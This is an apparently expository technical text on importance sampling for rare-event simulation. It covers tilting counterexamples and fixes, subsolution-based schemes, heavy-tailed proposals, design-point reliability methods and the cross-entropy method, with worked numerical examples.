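Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, proved that such proposals can perform worse than plain simulation. In their examples, the variance falls more slowly than that of plain simulation, grows as the failure becomes rarer, or is infinite.

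The two-sided normal problem shows the first two effects. Suppose failure means Z ≥ γ or Z ≤ −bγ, with b > 1, and the proposal is N(γ, 1). The lower region adds exp(γ²) · P(Z ≥ (b − 1)γ) to the second moment. This term behaves like exp(γ²[1 − (b − 1)²/2]). If b is below 2.41, it grows without limit as γ increases, although p goes to zero. If b is between 2.41 and 2.73, it shrinks, but more slowly than the variance of plain simulation. The tilt is logarithmically efficient only if b is at least 3. For every b above 1, the lower region's share of p vanishes as γ grows, so a calculation that keeps only the leading term of p omits that region.

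The variance can be infinite when the two tails have different shapes. If the lower tail of the nominal density falls like exp(−|x|/2) and the tilt towards the upper region has θ ≥ 1/2, the weights in the lower tail grow at least as fast as the density falls, so their average over any failure region there is infinite.

### Mixtures of tilts

Glasserman and Wang fixed each of their examples with a proposal that explicitly accounts for the less likely ways of failing. A simple way to do this is to use a mixture, where the simulator picks one of several tilts at random before each run. The importance weight then uses the density of the whole mixture, not just that of the chosen tilt.

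For the two-sided example, the proposal can draw from N(5, 1) or N(−5.2, 1) with probability one half each. The mixture density is at least half of either component's density, so a failing run's weight is at most twice what it would be under the tilt aimed at its own region. The second moment is about 8.3p², so reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 730 runs, only slightly more than the 570 needed for the one-sided problem.

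Chan and Lai (2007), in *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities*, developed mixtures of tilted distributions to address Glasserman and Wang's examples and proved that these mixtures are asymptotically optimal. However, the mixture must include the right tilts, and choosing them requires knowing where the failures lie.

Drawing half of the runs from the nominal distribution f and half from the tilt keeps every weight at or below 2, which rules out an infinite variance. But it doesn't find the failures that the tilt misses. In the two-sided example, 5,000 runs from f would contain 0.0005 failures below −5.2 on average, so the estimate would almost certainly remain 26% too low. Choi and Glynn add that the weights of the tilted failures roughly double, because only half of the runs now come from the tilt.

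### Tilts that depend on the state

With a mixture, the simulator picks a direction at the start of a run and keeps it. Paul Dupuis and Hui Wang instead let it choose a new tilt at every step, based on the run's current position. A fixed upward tilt is dangerous because it keeps pushing up even when a run has drifted far down, and if the run then fails at the bottom, its weight can be enormous. A tilt that depends on position can switch to pushing down in such a run.

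Dupuis and Wang derived their tilts from a game in which one player chooses the tilt to make the second moment small and the other chooses the path of the run to make it large. The value of the game gives the best exponential rate at which the second moment can shrink, and it satisfies a partial differential equation called the Isaacs equation. This equation is usually hard to solve exactly, and its solution often has kinks where the gradient isn't defined. *Subsolutions of an Isaacs equation and efficient schemes for importance sampling* (Dupuis and Wang, 2005) showed that a subsolution, a smooth function that satisfies an inequality instead of the equation, is enough to construct and analyse an efficient scheme.

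For sums of independent steps, we can write the idea down directly. Let x be the sum so far divided by n, and let t be the fraction of the n steps already taken. A subsolution, in a convenient scaling, is a smooth function U(x, t) with two properties:

- ∂U/∂t ≥ Ψ(−∂U/∂x) everywhere
- U(x, 1) ≤ 0 for every final position x that counts as a failure

At each step, the simulator uses the tilt θ = −∂U/∂x. A step of size X adds −θX + Ψ(θ) to the logarithm of the weight and changes nU by about −θX + ∂U/∂t, which is at least as large by the first property. Over the whole run, the logarithm of the weight is therefore at most n times the change in U, apart from smaller terms. A failing run ends with U ≤ 0, so its weight is at most about exp(−nU(0, 0)). If U(0, 0) equals the rate at which p decays, the scheme is logarithmically efficient. This is the earlier proof without the requirement that all the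 failures lie on one side.

Take the example of Choi and Glynn, in which the average of 20 standard normal steps must exceed 1 or fall below −1.2. The fixed tilts towards the two regions correspond to the functions

U₁ = (1 − x) − 0.5(1 − t)

U₂ = 1.2(1.2 + x) − 0.72(1 − t)

U₁ and U₂ both satisfy the first property with equality. Neither satisfies the second, because U₁ is positive in the lower region and U₂ is positive in the upper region. But the smaller of the two is at most zero in both regions, and it starts at 0.5, the decay rate of p. The simulator therefore gives the next step a mean of −1.2 if the sum after j steps is below −(2 + j/10), and a mean of 1 otherwise.

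The minimum of U₁ and U₂ has a kink where the two are equal, so it has to be smoothed. One way is to use

U = −δ log(exp(−U₁/δ) + exp(−U₂/δ))

with a small δ. The tilt is then a weighted average of 1 and −1.2, with weights that shift gradually as the run moves. The first property survives because Ψ is convex, and the starting value drops by at most δ log 2.

A tilt that depends on the state can also remove the √n growth in the number of runs. L'Ecuyer and colleagues analyse a scheme by Jose Blanchet and Peter Glynn for normal steps. It sets the mean of each step to roughly the remaining distance divided by the number of steps left, and draws the last step from the distribution conditioned on failure, so every run fails. As n grows, the overshoot stays bounded instead of growing like √n as it does under a fixed tilt, and the relative moments of every order are also bounded. For other light-tailed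 steps, Blanchet and Glynn had to modify the scheme. The modified version stops tilting when a run gets close to the threshold and switches to a fixed tilt when the required average becomes very large, because the approximation behind the scheme is poor in both cases.

### Two queues in a row

A fixed tilt can be ineffective for a queueing network even when there is only one failure region. An example is the pair of queues described earlier, which fails if it fills to n customers before it next empties. Let λ be the arrival rate and μ₁ and μ₂ the two service rates. By analogy with the single queue, the natural fixed proposal swaps λ with the smaller of μ₁ and μ₂.

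Take λ = 0.1 and μ₁ = μ₂ = 0.45, and exchange λ with μ₂. If we multiply the ratios along a failing run, its weight is

w = (λ/μ₂)ⁿ⁻¹ × [(μ₁ + μ₂)/(μ₁ + λ)]ᴷ

where K counts the events that happen while the second queue is empty and the first is not. The first factor, 0.222ⁿ⁻¹, shrinks at the same exponential rate as p. The second factor multiplies the weight by 1.64 for every event counted in K. In those states the second server has no one to serve, so the exchange changes the total rate of events, and the ratios no longer cancel.

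A single path is enough to show that the proposal is not logarithmically efficient. Suppose n customers arrive before the first server finishes with any of them. Under the proposal, each arrival after the first has probability 1/2 and multiplies the weight by 0.364. This path therefore adds (0.5 × 0.364²)ⁿ⁻¹, or about 0.066ⁿ⁻¹, to the second moment. But p² shrinks faster, like 0.049ⁿ apart from a polynomial factor, so m₂ grows exponentially, by a factor of at least 1.34 per extra customer in the long run.

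Dupuis, Sezer and Wang solved this problem with subsolutions in *Dynamic importance sampling for queueing networks* (2007). An empty queue changes which events can happen, and therefore the function that replaces Ψ. A subsolution must satisfy a separate inequality wherever a queue is empty, and the function that corresponds to the simple exchange of rates violates the inequality for an empty second queue. Their method therefore uses different rates near such boundaries and blends them smoothly with the rates used elsewhere. They constructed efficient schemes for any number of queues in a row and for two queues with feedback, where some customers return for more service. The schemes cover overflows of individual buffers and of the total population.

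These networks have exponentially distributed times between events. *Importance sampling for non-Markovian tandem queues using subsolutions* extends the approach to general arrival and service times, but its proof of efficiency assumes that these times are bounded and relies on an unproved conjecture.

Choi and Glynn consider state-dependent schemes hard to implement and argue that a fixed tilt is often accurate enough, which is true if the failures it misses contribute little to p. A subsolution removes that condition, but constructing one requires knowing the distribution of the next step in every state, locating all the ways of failing, and finding a function that satisfies the inequalities.

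### Heavy tails

Exponential tilting requires E[exp(θX)] to be finite for some positive θ. If P(X > t) falls like a power of t, exp(θx) grows faster than the density decays, so the expectation is infinite for every positive θ and the tilted density doesn't exist. The same is true of the lognormal distribution, a common model for large insurance claims.

Heavy-tailed systems also fail differently. An extreme sum of heavy-tailed steps usually contains one huge step and otherwise ordinary ones, whereas in an extreme sum of light-tailed steps, all the steps tend to be somewhat larger than usual. A proposal that enlarges every step would therefore produce the wrong kind of failure for a heavy-tailed system.

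Suppose an insurer receives ten independent claims, each with P(X > x) = (1 + x)⁻³, and fails if they total more than 1,000. The failure probability is close to the probability that one claim exceeds 1,000 minus the average total of the other nine, which gives p ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁸. The simulator can pick one of the ten claims at random, draw it from the nominal distribution conditioned on exceeding 100, and draw the other nine from the nominal distribution. This proposal can produce every possible failure, because a total above 1,000 requires at least one claim above 100.

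The weight of a run is 10 · P(X > 100) divided by the number of claims above 100, so it is at most 9.7 × 10⁻⁶. The relative second moment m₂ is at most this bound divided by p, or about 960. A relative error of 10% therefore takes at most about 96,000 runs, compared with 10¹⁰ for plain simulation. If the threshold rises from 1,000 to t and the simulator uses t/10 in place of 100, m₂ never exceeds about 1,000, so the proposal has bounded relative error even though only about one run in a thousand fails.

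The number of claims isn't always fixed in advance. L'Ecuyer and colleagues consider an insurer that operates indefinitely. Each period changes its cumulative loss by a random amount D, the claims minus the premiums, with a negative mean and a heavy upper tail. The insurer is ruined if the loss ever exceeds its initial reserve. Blanchet and Glynn built a proposal for this problem from a classical approximation. When the remaining reserve d is large, the probability of eventual ruin is close to P(V > d), where V is a non-negative random variable with

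P(V > t) = min(1, (1/|E[D]|) ∫ P(D > s) ds), with the integral running from t to infinity

At each step, the simulator draws D conditioned on D + V > d + c, where c is a suitable constant. The condition can hold because V is large, in which case D is an ordinary step, or because D is large. When d is large, most steps are ordinary, and occasionally one jump uses up the whole reserve. The chance of such a jump at each step is roughly proportional to 1/d, so the proposal reproduces both the size of the loss that exhausts the reserve and the long wait before it.

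Blanchet and Glynn proved that this proposal has bounded relative error, and L'Ecuyer and colleagues showed that a suitable c also bounds the relative moment of any chosen higher order. They warn that the approximation to the ruin probability must be accurate over a very wide range of states. In one of their examples, the approximation is exact at any given loss once the reserve is large enough, but poor at losses closer to ruin. Higher relative moments can then grow without bound, because a single jump can carry the run to those losses.

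## Sampling around the most probable failure point

Tilting theory suits failures that build up over many similar random steps. Structural engineers usually face a different problem. A bridge model might have a few dozen uncertain inputs, such as steel strengths and wind loads, and require a slow calculation to determine whether the bridge holds. Engineers therefore look for the most probable combination of inputs that causes failure and approximate the failure region by a simple shape around that point. This method was first used to estimate the failure probability p without simulation, but it also provides a proposal for importance sampling.

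### Finding the design point

The analyst starts by converting the inputs to independent standard normal variables. An independent continuous input xᵢ with cumulative distribution function Fᵢ becomes

uᵢ = Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(xᵢ))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the inputs depend on each other, the analyst converts them one at a time, using the distribution of each input given the earlier ones. The conversion leaves p unchanged. But the density of u depends only on the distance from the origin, so the most probable failure is now simply the closest one.

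The limit-state function G(u) is positive if the structure holds and negative if it fails. It is often capacity minus load. Suppose that a cable's strength is normal with a mean of 10 tonnes and a standard deviation of 1, and that its load is normal with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.75. Then

G(u) = 5 + u₁ − 0.75u₂

The design point u* is the closest point to the origin where G(u) ≤ 0, and its distance from the origin is the reliability index β. For the cable, β = 5/√(1 + 0.75²) = 4 and u* = (−3.2, 2.4), where the strength and the load are both 6.8 tonnes. So the most probable failure combines a weak cable with a heavy load.

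If G is nonlinear, finding u* is a constrained optimisation problem. A common method computes G and its gradient at the current point u, replaces G by its linear approximation there, and moves to the point closest to the origin where the approximation is zero:

u_new = [∇G · u − G(u)] ∇G / |∇G|²

The analyst repeats this until the point stops moving. For the cable, one step from the origin is enough.

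### First- and second-order estimates

The first-order reliability method (FORM) replaces the boundary of the failure region by its tangent plane at the design point. The plane lies at distance β from the origin, so

p ≈ Φ(−β)

This is exact for the cable, giving 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, but it can be badly wrong for a curved boundary, particularly if there are many inputs.

The second-order reliability method (SORM) takes curvature into account. With n inputs, the boundary has n − 1 principal curvatures κᵢ at the design point, which count as positive if the boundary bends away from the origin. Karl Breitung's formula from 1984 is

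p ≈ Φ(−β) ∏ (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2)

At a sideways distance v from the design point, curvature raises the boundary by h = κv²/2 above the tangent plane, which multiplies the density there by about exp(−βh). Averaging this factor over a standard normal v gives the correction (1 + βκ)^(−1/2).

Suppose a problem has 100 inputs, β = 4 and 99 curvatures of 0.02, all bending the failure region away from the origin. In Breitung's formula, each curvature reduces the estimate by only 4%, but all 99 together divide it by 1.08^49.5, or about 45, lowering it from 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.0 × 10⁻⁷.

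If the boundary is exactly a paraboloid with these curvatures, we can compute p by numerical integration, which gives 3.8 × 10⁻⁷. The first-order estimate is about 83 times too large, and Breitung's is 1.8 times too large. His formula omits a factor of about exp(−h²/2), where h is the amount by which the 99 directions together raise the boundary at a typical failure. This factor is close to 1 when h is small, but here h is about 0.9.

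*Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (Wang, Katsevich and Tong, 2026) explains that the ratio of the second-order estimate to p tends to 1 as β grows with the number of inputs fixed. An analyst can't tell from this limit how large β must be for the estimate to be accurate with a given number of inputs, and neither formula comes with an error bar.

### Simulating from the design point

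Importance sampling can correct these errors. The usual proposal is N(u*, I), a normal distribution with the original unit variances and its mean moved to the design point. The weight of a run is

w(u) = exp(−u* · u + β²/2)

The estimate is unbiased even when the tangent plane fits badly or u* is inaccurate, because the simulation checks each run against the real boundary. An inaccurate u* does make the method less efficient.

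For the paraboloid, about one run in six fails under this proposal, and the relative second moment m₂ is about 15. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 1,400 runs, compared with 2.6 × 10⁸ for plain simulation.

N(u*, I) is also an exponential tilt of the standard normal. The design point u* minimises the large-deviations rate function, |u|²/2, over the failure region, and the corresponding tilt moves the mean there. The design point is therefore a dominating point, which *Dominating Points of Gaussian Extremes* (2018) describes as the natural place to centre a proposal. The proof of efficiency from the previous section carries over, provided every failure lies beyond the plane through u* perpendicular to the line from the origin to u*.

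### When the search goes wrong

Many structures have several design points, and an optimiser started from one place finds at most one of them. A proposal centred there can miss the failure regions around the others, just as a single tilt towards one of two tails can miss the other tail. The usual remedy is to repeat the search from different starting points and sample from a mixture with one component centred on each design point found.

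Searching the whole input space is impractical unless there are few inputs. *An efficient surrogate-aided importance sampling framework for reliability analysis* (2020) points out that covering the cube from −5 to 5 with one candidate per unit volume takes 10ᵈ candidates for d inputs. It suggests using gradients to search for several most probable points when d is large. This takes much less computation, but the search is not guaranteed to find them all.

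Sometimes the analyst can calculate every design point from the structure of the problem. In *Rare Event Simulation*, Beck and Zuev (2015) discuss systems such as buildings in earthquakes, which fail if a response exceeds its threshold at any time. If the system is linear and the shaking is Gaussian, the response at each time is a linear function of the inputs. The inputs that push it over the threshold at a given time therefore form a region with a flat boundary, whose design point is easy to calculate. They report that a proposal built from these elementary failure regions has a relative error of about 1/√N after N runs, however small p is, so 100 runs give an error of about 10%, even with thousands of inputs.

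The search also needs a usable gradient. If a program reports only "failed" or "held", the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the update formula can't give a search direction. Discrete inputs cause a similar problem because the limit-state function jumps when one of them changes value. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) replaces the gradient search with adaptive sampling for such problems. If G is continuous but the program doesn't provide derivatives, the analyst can estimate them by changing one input at a time, which takes n + 1 runs per step. Numerical noise in G can then hide the small differences between those runs.

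### Many inputs

With many inputs, the design point is far from typical failures because high-dimensional normal samples concentrate in a shell far from the origin. In the paraboloid example, the design point is 4 units from the origin, and a typical failing run is about 9.5 units from the design point.

The distance alone is not a problem, because runs drawn from N(u*, I) also lie about 10 units from u*. The weight depends only on the coordinate along the line from the origin to u*, so the other 99 coordinates don't add to its variance as long as the proposal leaves their distribution unchanged.

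If the proposal doubles the variance of each of these 99 coordinates, m₂ grows by a factor of (2/√3)⁹⁹, about 1.5 million, even for a flat boundary. If the proposal halves the variances, m₂ is infinite. Au and Beck found in *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions* that design-point proposals can still work with many standard normal inputs, but only under certain conditions.

The shape of the boundary matters too. Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, concluded that choosing a suitable proposal is practically impossible for strongly nonlinear problems in high dimension, according to the summary in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*.

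As an extreme example, suppose that a system with 100 inputs fails if |u| ≥ 15. The true failure probability p is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹, while the first-order estimate is 4 × 10⁻⁵¹. Every point on the sphere |u| = 15 is a design point, but moving the sphere's centre very slightly leaves only one design point and hardly changes either probability. With a normal proposal centred at that point, practically every run fails. Yet 10,000 runs would typically give an estimate more than ten orders of magnitude too small, because most of the failure probability lies in other directions.

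Few engineering problems are this bad. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* concludes that FORM may work well in many high-dimensional problems but gives no indication of how accurate its answer is. Beck and Zuev, however, call FORM and SORM inapplicable to dynamic systems because the input history has so many dimensions.

### Following the shape of the boundary

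Even with a single design point and a gently curved boundary, N(u*, I) wastes many runs, as N(5, 1) did, because its samples fall short of the boundary or overshoot it. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed GeoIS, which uses the second-order approximation as a proposal instead of as the final answer.

In standard normal units, the method first draws the coordinates along the tangent plane from a normal distribution with covariance H⁻¹, where H = I + βK and K is the matrix of curvatures at u*. It then places the run on the quadratic approximation to the boundary and moves it into the failure region by an exponentially distributed distance with mean 1/β. The resulting runs closely resemble real failures. For example, for a single normal variable above 5, the mean distance 1/β is 0.2, close to the true average overshoot of 0.19.

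These runs would miss some failures wherever the true boundary lies below the quadratic one. GeoIS therefore moves each run inwards with probability w and outwards with probability 1 − w. This satisfies the support condition, so the estimator is unbiased. The estimate equals the second-order value of p multiplied by an average of weights, so the simulation corrects the second-order formula.

If the boundary is exactly quadratic, the outward moves are unnecessary. We calculate that with w = 1, the relative variance of one run for the paraboloid is about 0.08, compared with 14 for N(u*, I). About eight runs would then give a relative error of 10%, whereas w = 1/2 would require about 120 runs.

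Wang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the GeoIS estimate coincides with that of a truncated version, whose squared relative error is at most a constant divided by N, apart from an exponentially small term. The leading part of this error is (1/w − 1)/N. The proof assumes the following:

- the inputs are Gaussian, and there is only one design point
- near that point the boundary has four continuous derivatives, H is positive definite, and the true boundary does not fall too far below the quadratic one
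- all failures far from the design point are less probable than it by a definite margin
- β² is at least twice the number of inputs, and the second, third and fourth derivatives of the boundary are small enough for the given β and number of inputs

The last requirement severely limits the number of inputs. At β = 6, where the first-order estimate is about 10⁻⁹, the theorem allows at most 18. With 100 inputs, β must be at least 14.1, which corresponds to a first-order estimate of about 10⁻⁴⁵. The paraboloid example is therefore far outside the guarantee, although the method works well on it. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some assumptions concern the whole failure region, so a user can't check them from the boundary near u* alone.

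In the paper's experiments, GeoIS outperformed N(u*, I) and normal proposals fitted by the cross-entropy method. With β = 5 and 11 inputs, its squared relative error was about 100 times smaller than that of the best fitted normal for a parabolic boundary with w = 1, and about ten times smaller for an ellipsoidal one with w = 0.9. A third test used losses on an investment portfolio.

The most realistic test was a diffusion equation with a random coefficient. GeoIS performed about equally well with 11 and 150 inputs, far beyond what the theorem covers. At large N, another method that adapts the proposal only in a few important directions matched GeoIS with w = 1/2, but not with w = 0.9. The failure in this test was also fairly common, with β ≈ 3.5 and a first-order estimate of its probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴.

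GeoIS also needs the full matrix of second derivatives at u*. For the diffusion equation, computing it took two extra equation solves for each tangent direction. None of the experiments tested a case with a second design point.

### Dominating points of a learned model

For some models, an optimiser can find every dominating point and prove that none is missing. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* for failures that occur when a trained model's output reaches a threshold γ. They assumed a piecewise linear model and inputs drawn from a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians.

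The algorithm works in standard normal units and starts by finding the failing point a₁ closest to the origin. It then removes all points beyond the plane that passes through a₁ perpendicular to the line from the origin to a₁, and looks for the closest failing point among the rest. It repeats this until no failures remain. The proposal is an equally weighted mixture of r normal distributions, one centred on each of the r points found.

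Every failing run lies beyond the plane of at least one of these points, so its weight is at most r exp(−|a₁|²/2). This bound leads to a proof of logarithmic efficiency as γ grows. The proof requires that the output can exceed any threshold. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, doesn't strictly meet this condition because its output is bounded.

Each search is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Many neural networks use rectified linear units, which compute y = max(x, 0). If x always lies between l < 0 and u > 0, a variable z that can only be 0 or 1 turns this into linear constraints:

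y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x − l(1 − z), y ≤ uz

They force y = x when z = 1 and y = 0 when z = 0. The number of variables and constraints grows linearly with the number of neurons, but the time to solve a mixed-integer program can grow exponentially.

Bai and colleagues ran their largest test on a telescope data set with ten features per image, using a forest of ten trees and a network with two hidden layers and 20 neurons. They added Gaussian noise to one correctly classified image and estimated the probability that the classification would change. The search found 53 dominating points for the forest and 217 for the network, and 50,000 runs gave tight confidence intervals. These intervals are more trustworthy than usual because the search had already shown that no failure region was missed, at least up to the solver's numerical tolerance. But the models were very small even for 2020, and the network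 needed 217 points with only ten inputs.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) applies the same search to systems whose equations aren't available. It runs the system on a set of inputs, trains a neural network to separate the failures from the rest, then finds the dominating points of the learned failure region. The solver's proof of completeness applies to this learned region. If the training runs include no example of one kind of failure, the network may label the inputs that cause it as safe, and the search will then find no dominating point among them.

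## The cross-entropy method

Design-point methods need an optimiser that can find the edge of the failure region, usually using a gradient. The cross-entropy method replaces this search with repeated sampling. The analyst runs simulations under the nominal distribution, selects the runs that came closest to failing, and fits a new proposal to them, then repeats the process with samples from that proposal until failures are common. This requires only a score for how close each run came to failing and a family of distributions to choose the proposal from.

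### From the ideal proposal to a weighted fit

Write q(x; v) for a member of the family, where v stands for its parameters, such as means and variances. The aim is to find the v that brings q closest to the zero-variance distribution g in forward Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(g‖q) = ∫ g(x) log g(x) dx − ∫ g(x) log q(x; v) dx

The first integral doesn't depend on v, so the best v maximises the second. (With its minus sign, the second term is the cross-entropy of g and q, which gives the method its name.) Substituting g = If/p and dropping the constant 1/p leaves

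maximise ∫ I(x) f(x) log q(x; v) dx

The unknown p has disappeared. If the analyst already has runs x₁, …, x_N from some earlier proposal q(x; u), importance sampling turns the integral into a sum:

maximise Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ) log q(xᵢ; v), where w(x) = f(x)/q(x; u)

This is a weighted maximum likelihood fit to the failing runs. The weights correct for drawing the runs from q(x; u) instead of f.

For many families the solution is a simple formula. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, derive it for exponential families, whose densities have the form h(x) exp(θ·t(x) − A(θ)). The gradient of A is the mean of t(X) under the proposal, so setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

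mean of t(X) under the new proposal = Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ) t(xᵢ) / Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ)

The fit therefore matches moments. It sets the mean of a normal proposal to the weighted average of the failing runs and, if the covariance is free, sets the covariance to their weighted covariance. For a discrete input, the new probability of each value is its weighted frequency among the failing runs.

The exponential tilts of a density form an exponential family with sufficient statistic t(x) = x. Large-deviations theory places the mean of the tilted density at the most probable failure, while the cross-entropy method places it at the average failure.

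### The multilevel algorithm

The weighted fit needs failing runs, and a pilot sample contains none when p is one in a billion. The standard solution is to work through a series of easier thresholds. Given a sample size N, a fraction ρ and the real threshold γ, the algorithm is:

1. Set v₀ to the parameters of the nominal distribution, and t to 1.
2. Draw N runs from q(x; vₜ₋₁) and compute their scores.
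3. Set γₜ to the score that the top fraction ρ of the runs reach. If this exceeds γ, use γ instead.
4. Fit vₜ to the runs that score at least γₜ (the elite runs), with weights f(x)/q(x; vₜ₋₁).
5. If γₜ is still below γ, add 1 to t and return to step 2.
6. Otherwise, draw N₁ fresh runs from q(x; vₜ) and compute p̂ as usual.

The last step needs fresh runs because the earlier ones helped shape the proposal, so reusing them could bias the estimate. Kroese and his co-authors suggest N = 1,000 and N₁ = 100,000 as typical sizes, with ρ between 0.01 and 0.1.

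*A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) applies the algorithm to a small network with five links of random length. Failure means the shortest route between two nodes is longer than 2. The nominal mean lengths are 0.25, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. After five rounds of 1,000 runs, the fitted means were 1.69, 1.90, 0.13, 0.71 and 0.56, so the algorithm had lengthened four links and left the third almost unchanged. A final 100,000 runs gave p ≈ 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 3%. Plain simulation needed 10⁸ runs and about 2,000 times as much computing time for the same precision. Owen had to read the critical path of his software project off a diagram, but here the fitted means showed which links mattered.

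### A normal variable above 5

In a simple example, Z is standard normal, failure means Z ≥ 5, the proposals are N(μ, 1), and ρ = 0.1. If we replace the samples with exact expectations, each round sets the threshold γₜ to μ + 1.28 and the new mean to E[Z | Z ≥ γₜ], which is the standard normal density at γₜ divided by P(Z ≥ γₜ).

| Round | Threshold γₜ | New mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
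| 2 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 5.19 |

In the fourth round, the top tenth of the runs exceed 6.08, so step 3 lowers the threshold to 5. The final mean, 5.19, is the average of Z over all failures.

The tilt from large-deviations theory has mean 5, and the mean that minimises the variance is 5.10. The relative second moments m₂ are 6.68 for the tilt, 6.65 for the optimum and 6.67 for cross-entropy, so all three need about 570 runs for a relative error of 10%. With N = 1,000, cross-entropy takes 4,000 pilot runs to find its mean, about seven times as many as the estimate needs. The tilt needs no pilot runs, but only because we already know where this failure lies.

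The analyst could also choose v to minimise the variance of the estimator. Rubinstein's 1997 algorithm did this, but the minimisation rarely has a closed-form solution. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein reported in 2002 that the minimum-variance and cross-entropy choices of v tend to coincide as the failure becomes rarer. In the normal example, the gap between the two means shrinks roughly as 1/(2γ).

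### Choosing ρ and smoothing the updates

With a smaller ρ, the method takes bigger steps but bases each fit on fewer runs. With ρ = 0.01, the normal example needs three rounds instead of four, but each of the first two fits uses only ten of every 1,000 runs.

Kroese and colleagues note that, under certain technical conditions, the version with exact expectations always reaches γ if ρ is small enough. But the required ρ can be too small to be useful, and a poor choice of family can do more damage than a poor choice of ρ. Suppose that failure means |Z| ≥ 5, the score is |Z|, and only the mean of the normal proposal is free. The elite runs lie symmetrically about zero, so their mean is zero, the proposal stays at N(0, 1) and the threshold stays at 1.64. Reaching γ then requires ρ ≤ p, which amounts to plain simulation. If the variance is free as well, the standard deviation goes from 1 to 2.10,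 3.71 and 5.19, and the algorithm finishes in three rounds. The resulting proposal has m₂ ≈ 28, so a relative error of 10% takes about 2,700 runs.

Most implementations also smooth the updates by setting the new parameters to αv̂ₜ + (1 − α)vₜ₋₁, where v̂ₜ is the fitted value. This matters most for discrete inputs, where smoothing keeps a value's probability positive even if no elite run takes that value. Without smoothing, the fit would set that probability to zero and the value could never be sampled again, even if some failures require it.

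*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.4 to 0.9 as the usual range for α. In its test with 40 inputs, the relative error stayed between 3.8% and 4.8% as α varied from 0.25 to 0.9 and ρ from 0.05 to 0.5.

### What the convergence results cover

For static models, in which a run is a fixed list of inputs, Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein proved that the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds with probability 1. According to de Boer and colleagues' summary of the result, the fitted parameters are also consistent and asymptotically normal estimates of the best v. The proof assumes mild regularity conditions. Models that evolve over time, such as queues, require a different form of the update, which a later section covers.

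These results concern the search for the best member of the family, which may still be a bad proposal. For the event |Z| ≥ 5 and proposals N(μ, 1), the best member is the nominal distribution itself. For the event Z ≥ γ, by contrast, the best member has a mean of about γ + 1/γ, and the second-moment formula shows that it is logarithmically efficient.

They also give little information about samples of ordinary size. Kroese and colleagues consider 80 coins, each with a 0.1 probability of heads, and define failure as at least 48 heads, which has a probability of about 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. The best proposal gives every coin a 0.6 probability of heads, but the algorithm fits the 80 probabilities separately. After five rounds of 10,000 runs with ρ = 0.01, a final 50,000 runs gave an estimate of 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with an estimated relative error of 30%. This estimate was more than five of its estimated standard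 errors below the true probability.

Small errors in the fit add up across inputs. If the proposal shifts the mean of an irrelevant standard normal input by e, m₂ grows by a factor of exp(e²). With d such inputs and n effective elite runs, each e² is about 1/n on average, so the total factor is roughly exp(d/n). The fit therefore needs more effective elite runs than inputs, and many more if it includes covariances.

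Kroese and colleagues address this by drawing the pilot runs from the zero-variance distribution g using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces dependent runs whose long-run distribution is g. The fit then needs no weights. With 10,000 pilot draws, the method gave an estimate of 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸ with an estimated relative error of 1%. But a chain that starts in one failure region may never move to another, so the method suits problems with a single failure region.

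For networks with discrete components, *Bayesian improved cross entropy method with categorical mixture models* (Chan, Papaioannou and Straub, 2023) adds a prior distribution over the parameters to reduce overfitting.

### Mixtures and a smoother failure boundary

A mixture can cover several failure regions, but its components are hard to choose by hand. In *Fitting mixture importance sampling distributions via improved cross-entropy*, Brereton, Chan and Kroese (2011) introduced an adaptive method for choosing them. The means of the fitted components are also informative, since they often coincide with the "hot spots" where the system is likely to fail (*Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models*, 2018).

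Fitting a mixture to weighted runs has no closed-form solution, so analysts use the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The first computes, for every run, the probability that each component produced it. The second refits each component to all the runs, weighting each run by this probability times its importance weight.

The multilevel algorithm discards 90% or more of its runs in most rounds. In 2019, Iason Papaioannou, Sebastian Geyer and Daniel Straub published an improved version that uses all of them. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, describe how it works. Instead of lowering the threshold, it blurs the edge of the failure region. The target in round t is proportional to

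f(x) Φ((S(x) − γ)/σₜ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A run exactly at the threshold counts half, and a run that falls short by σₜ counts 0.16. As σₜ shrinks to zero, the target becomes g.

Each round sets σₜ so that the coefficient of variation of the weights (their standard deviation divided by their mean) is close to a preset value. Gao and Karniadakis use 4, which gives an effective sample size of about 59 for 1,000 runs. The rounds end when the blurred target is close enough to the real one, as measured by the coefficient of variation of I(x)/Φ((S(x) − γ)/σₜ). *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020) allows a logistic curve in place of Φ.

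### When the score is flat or misleading

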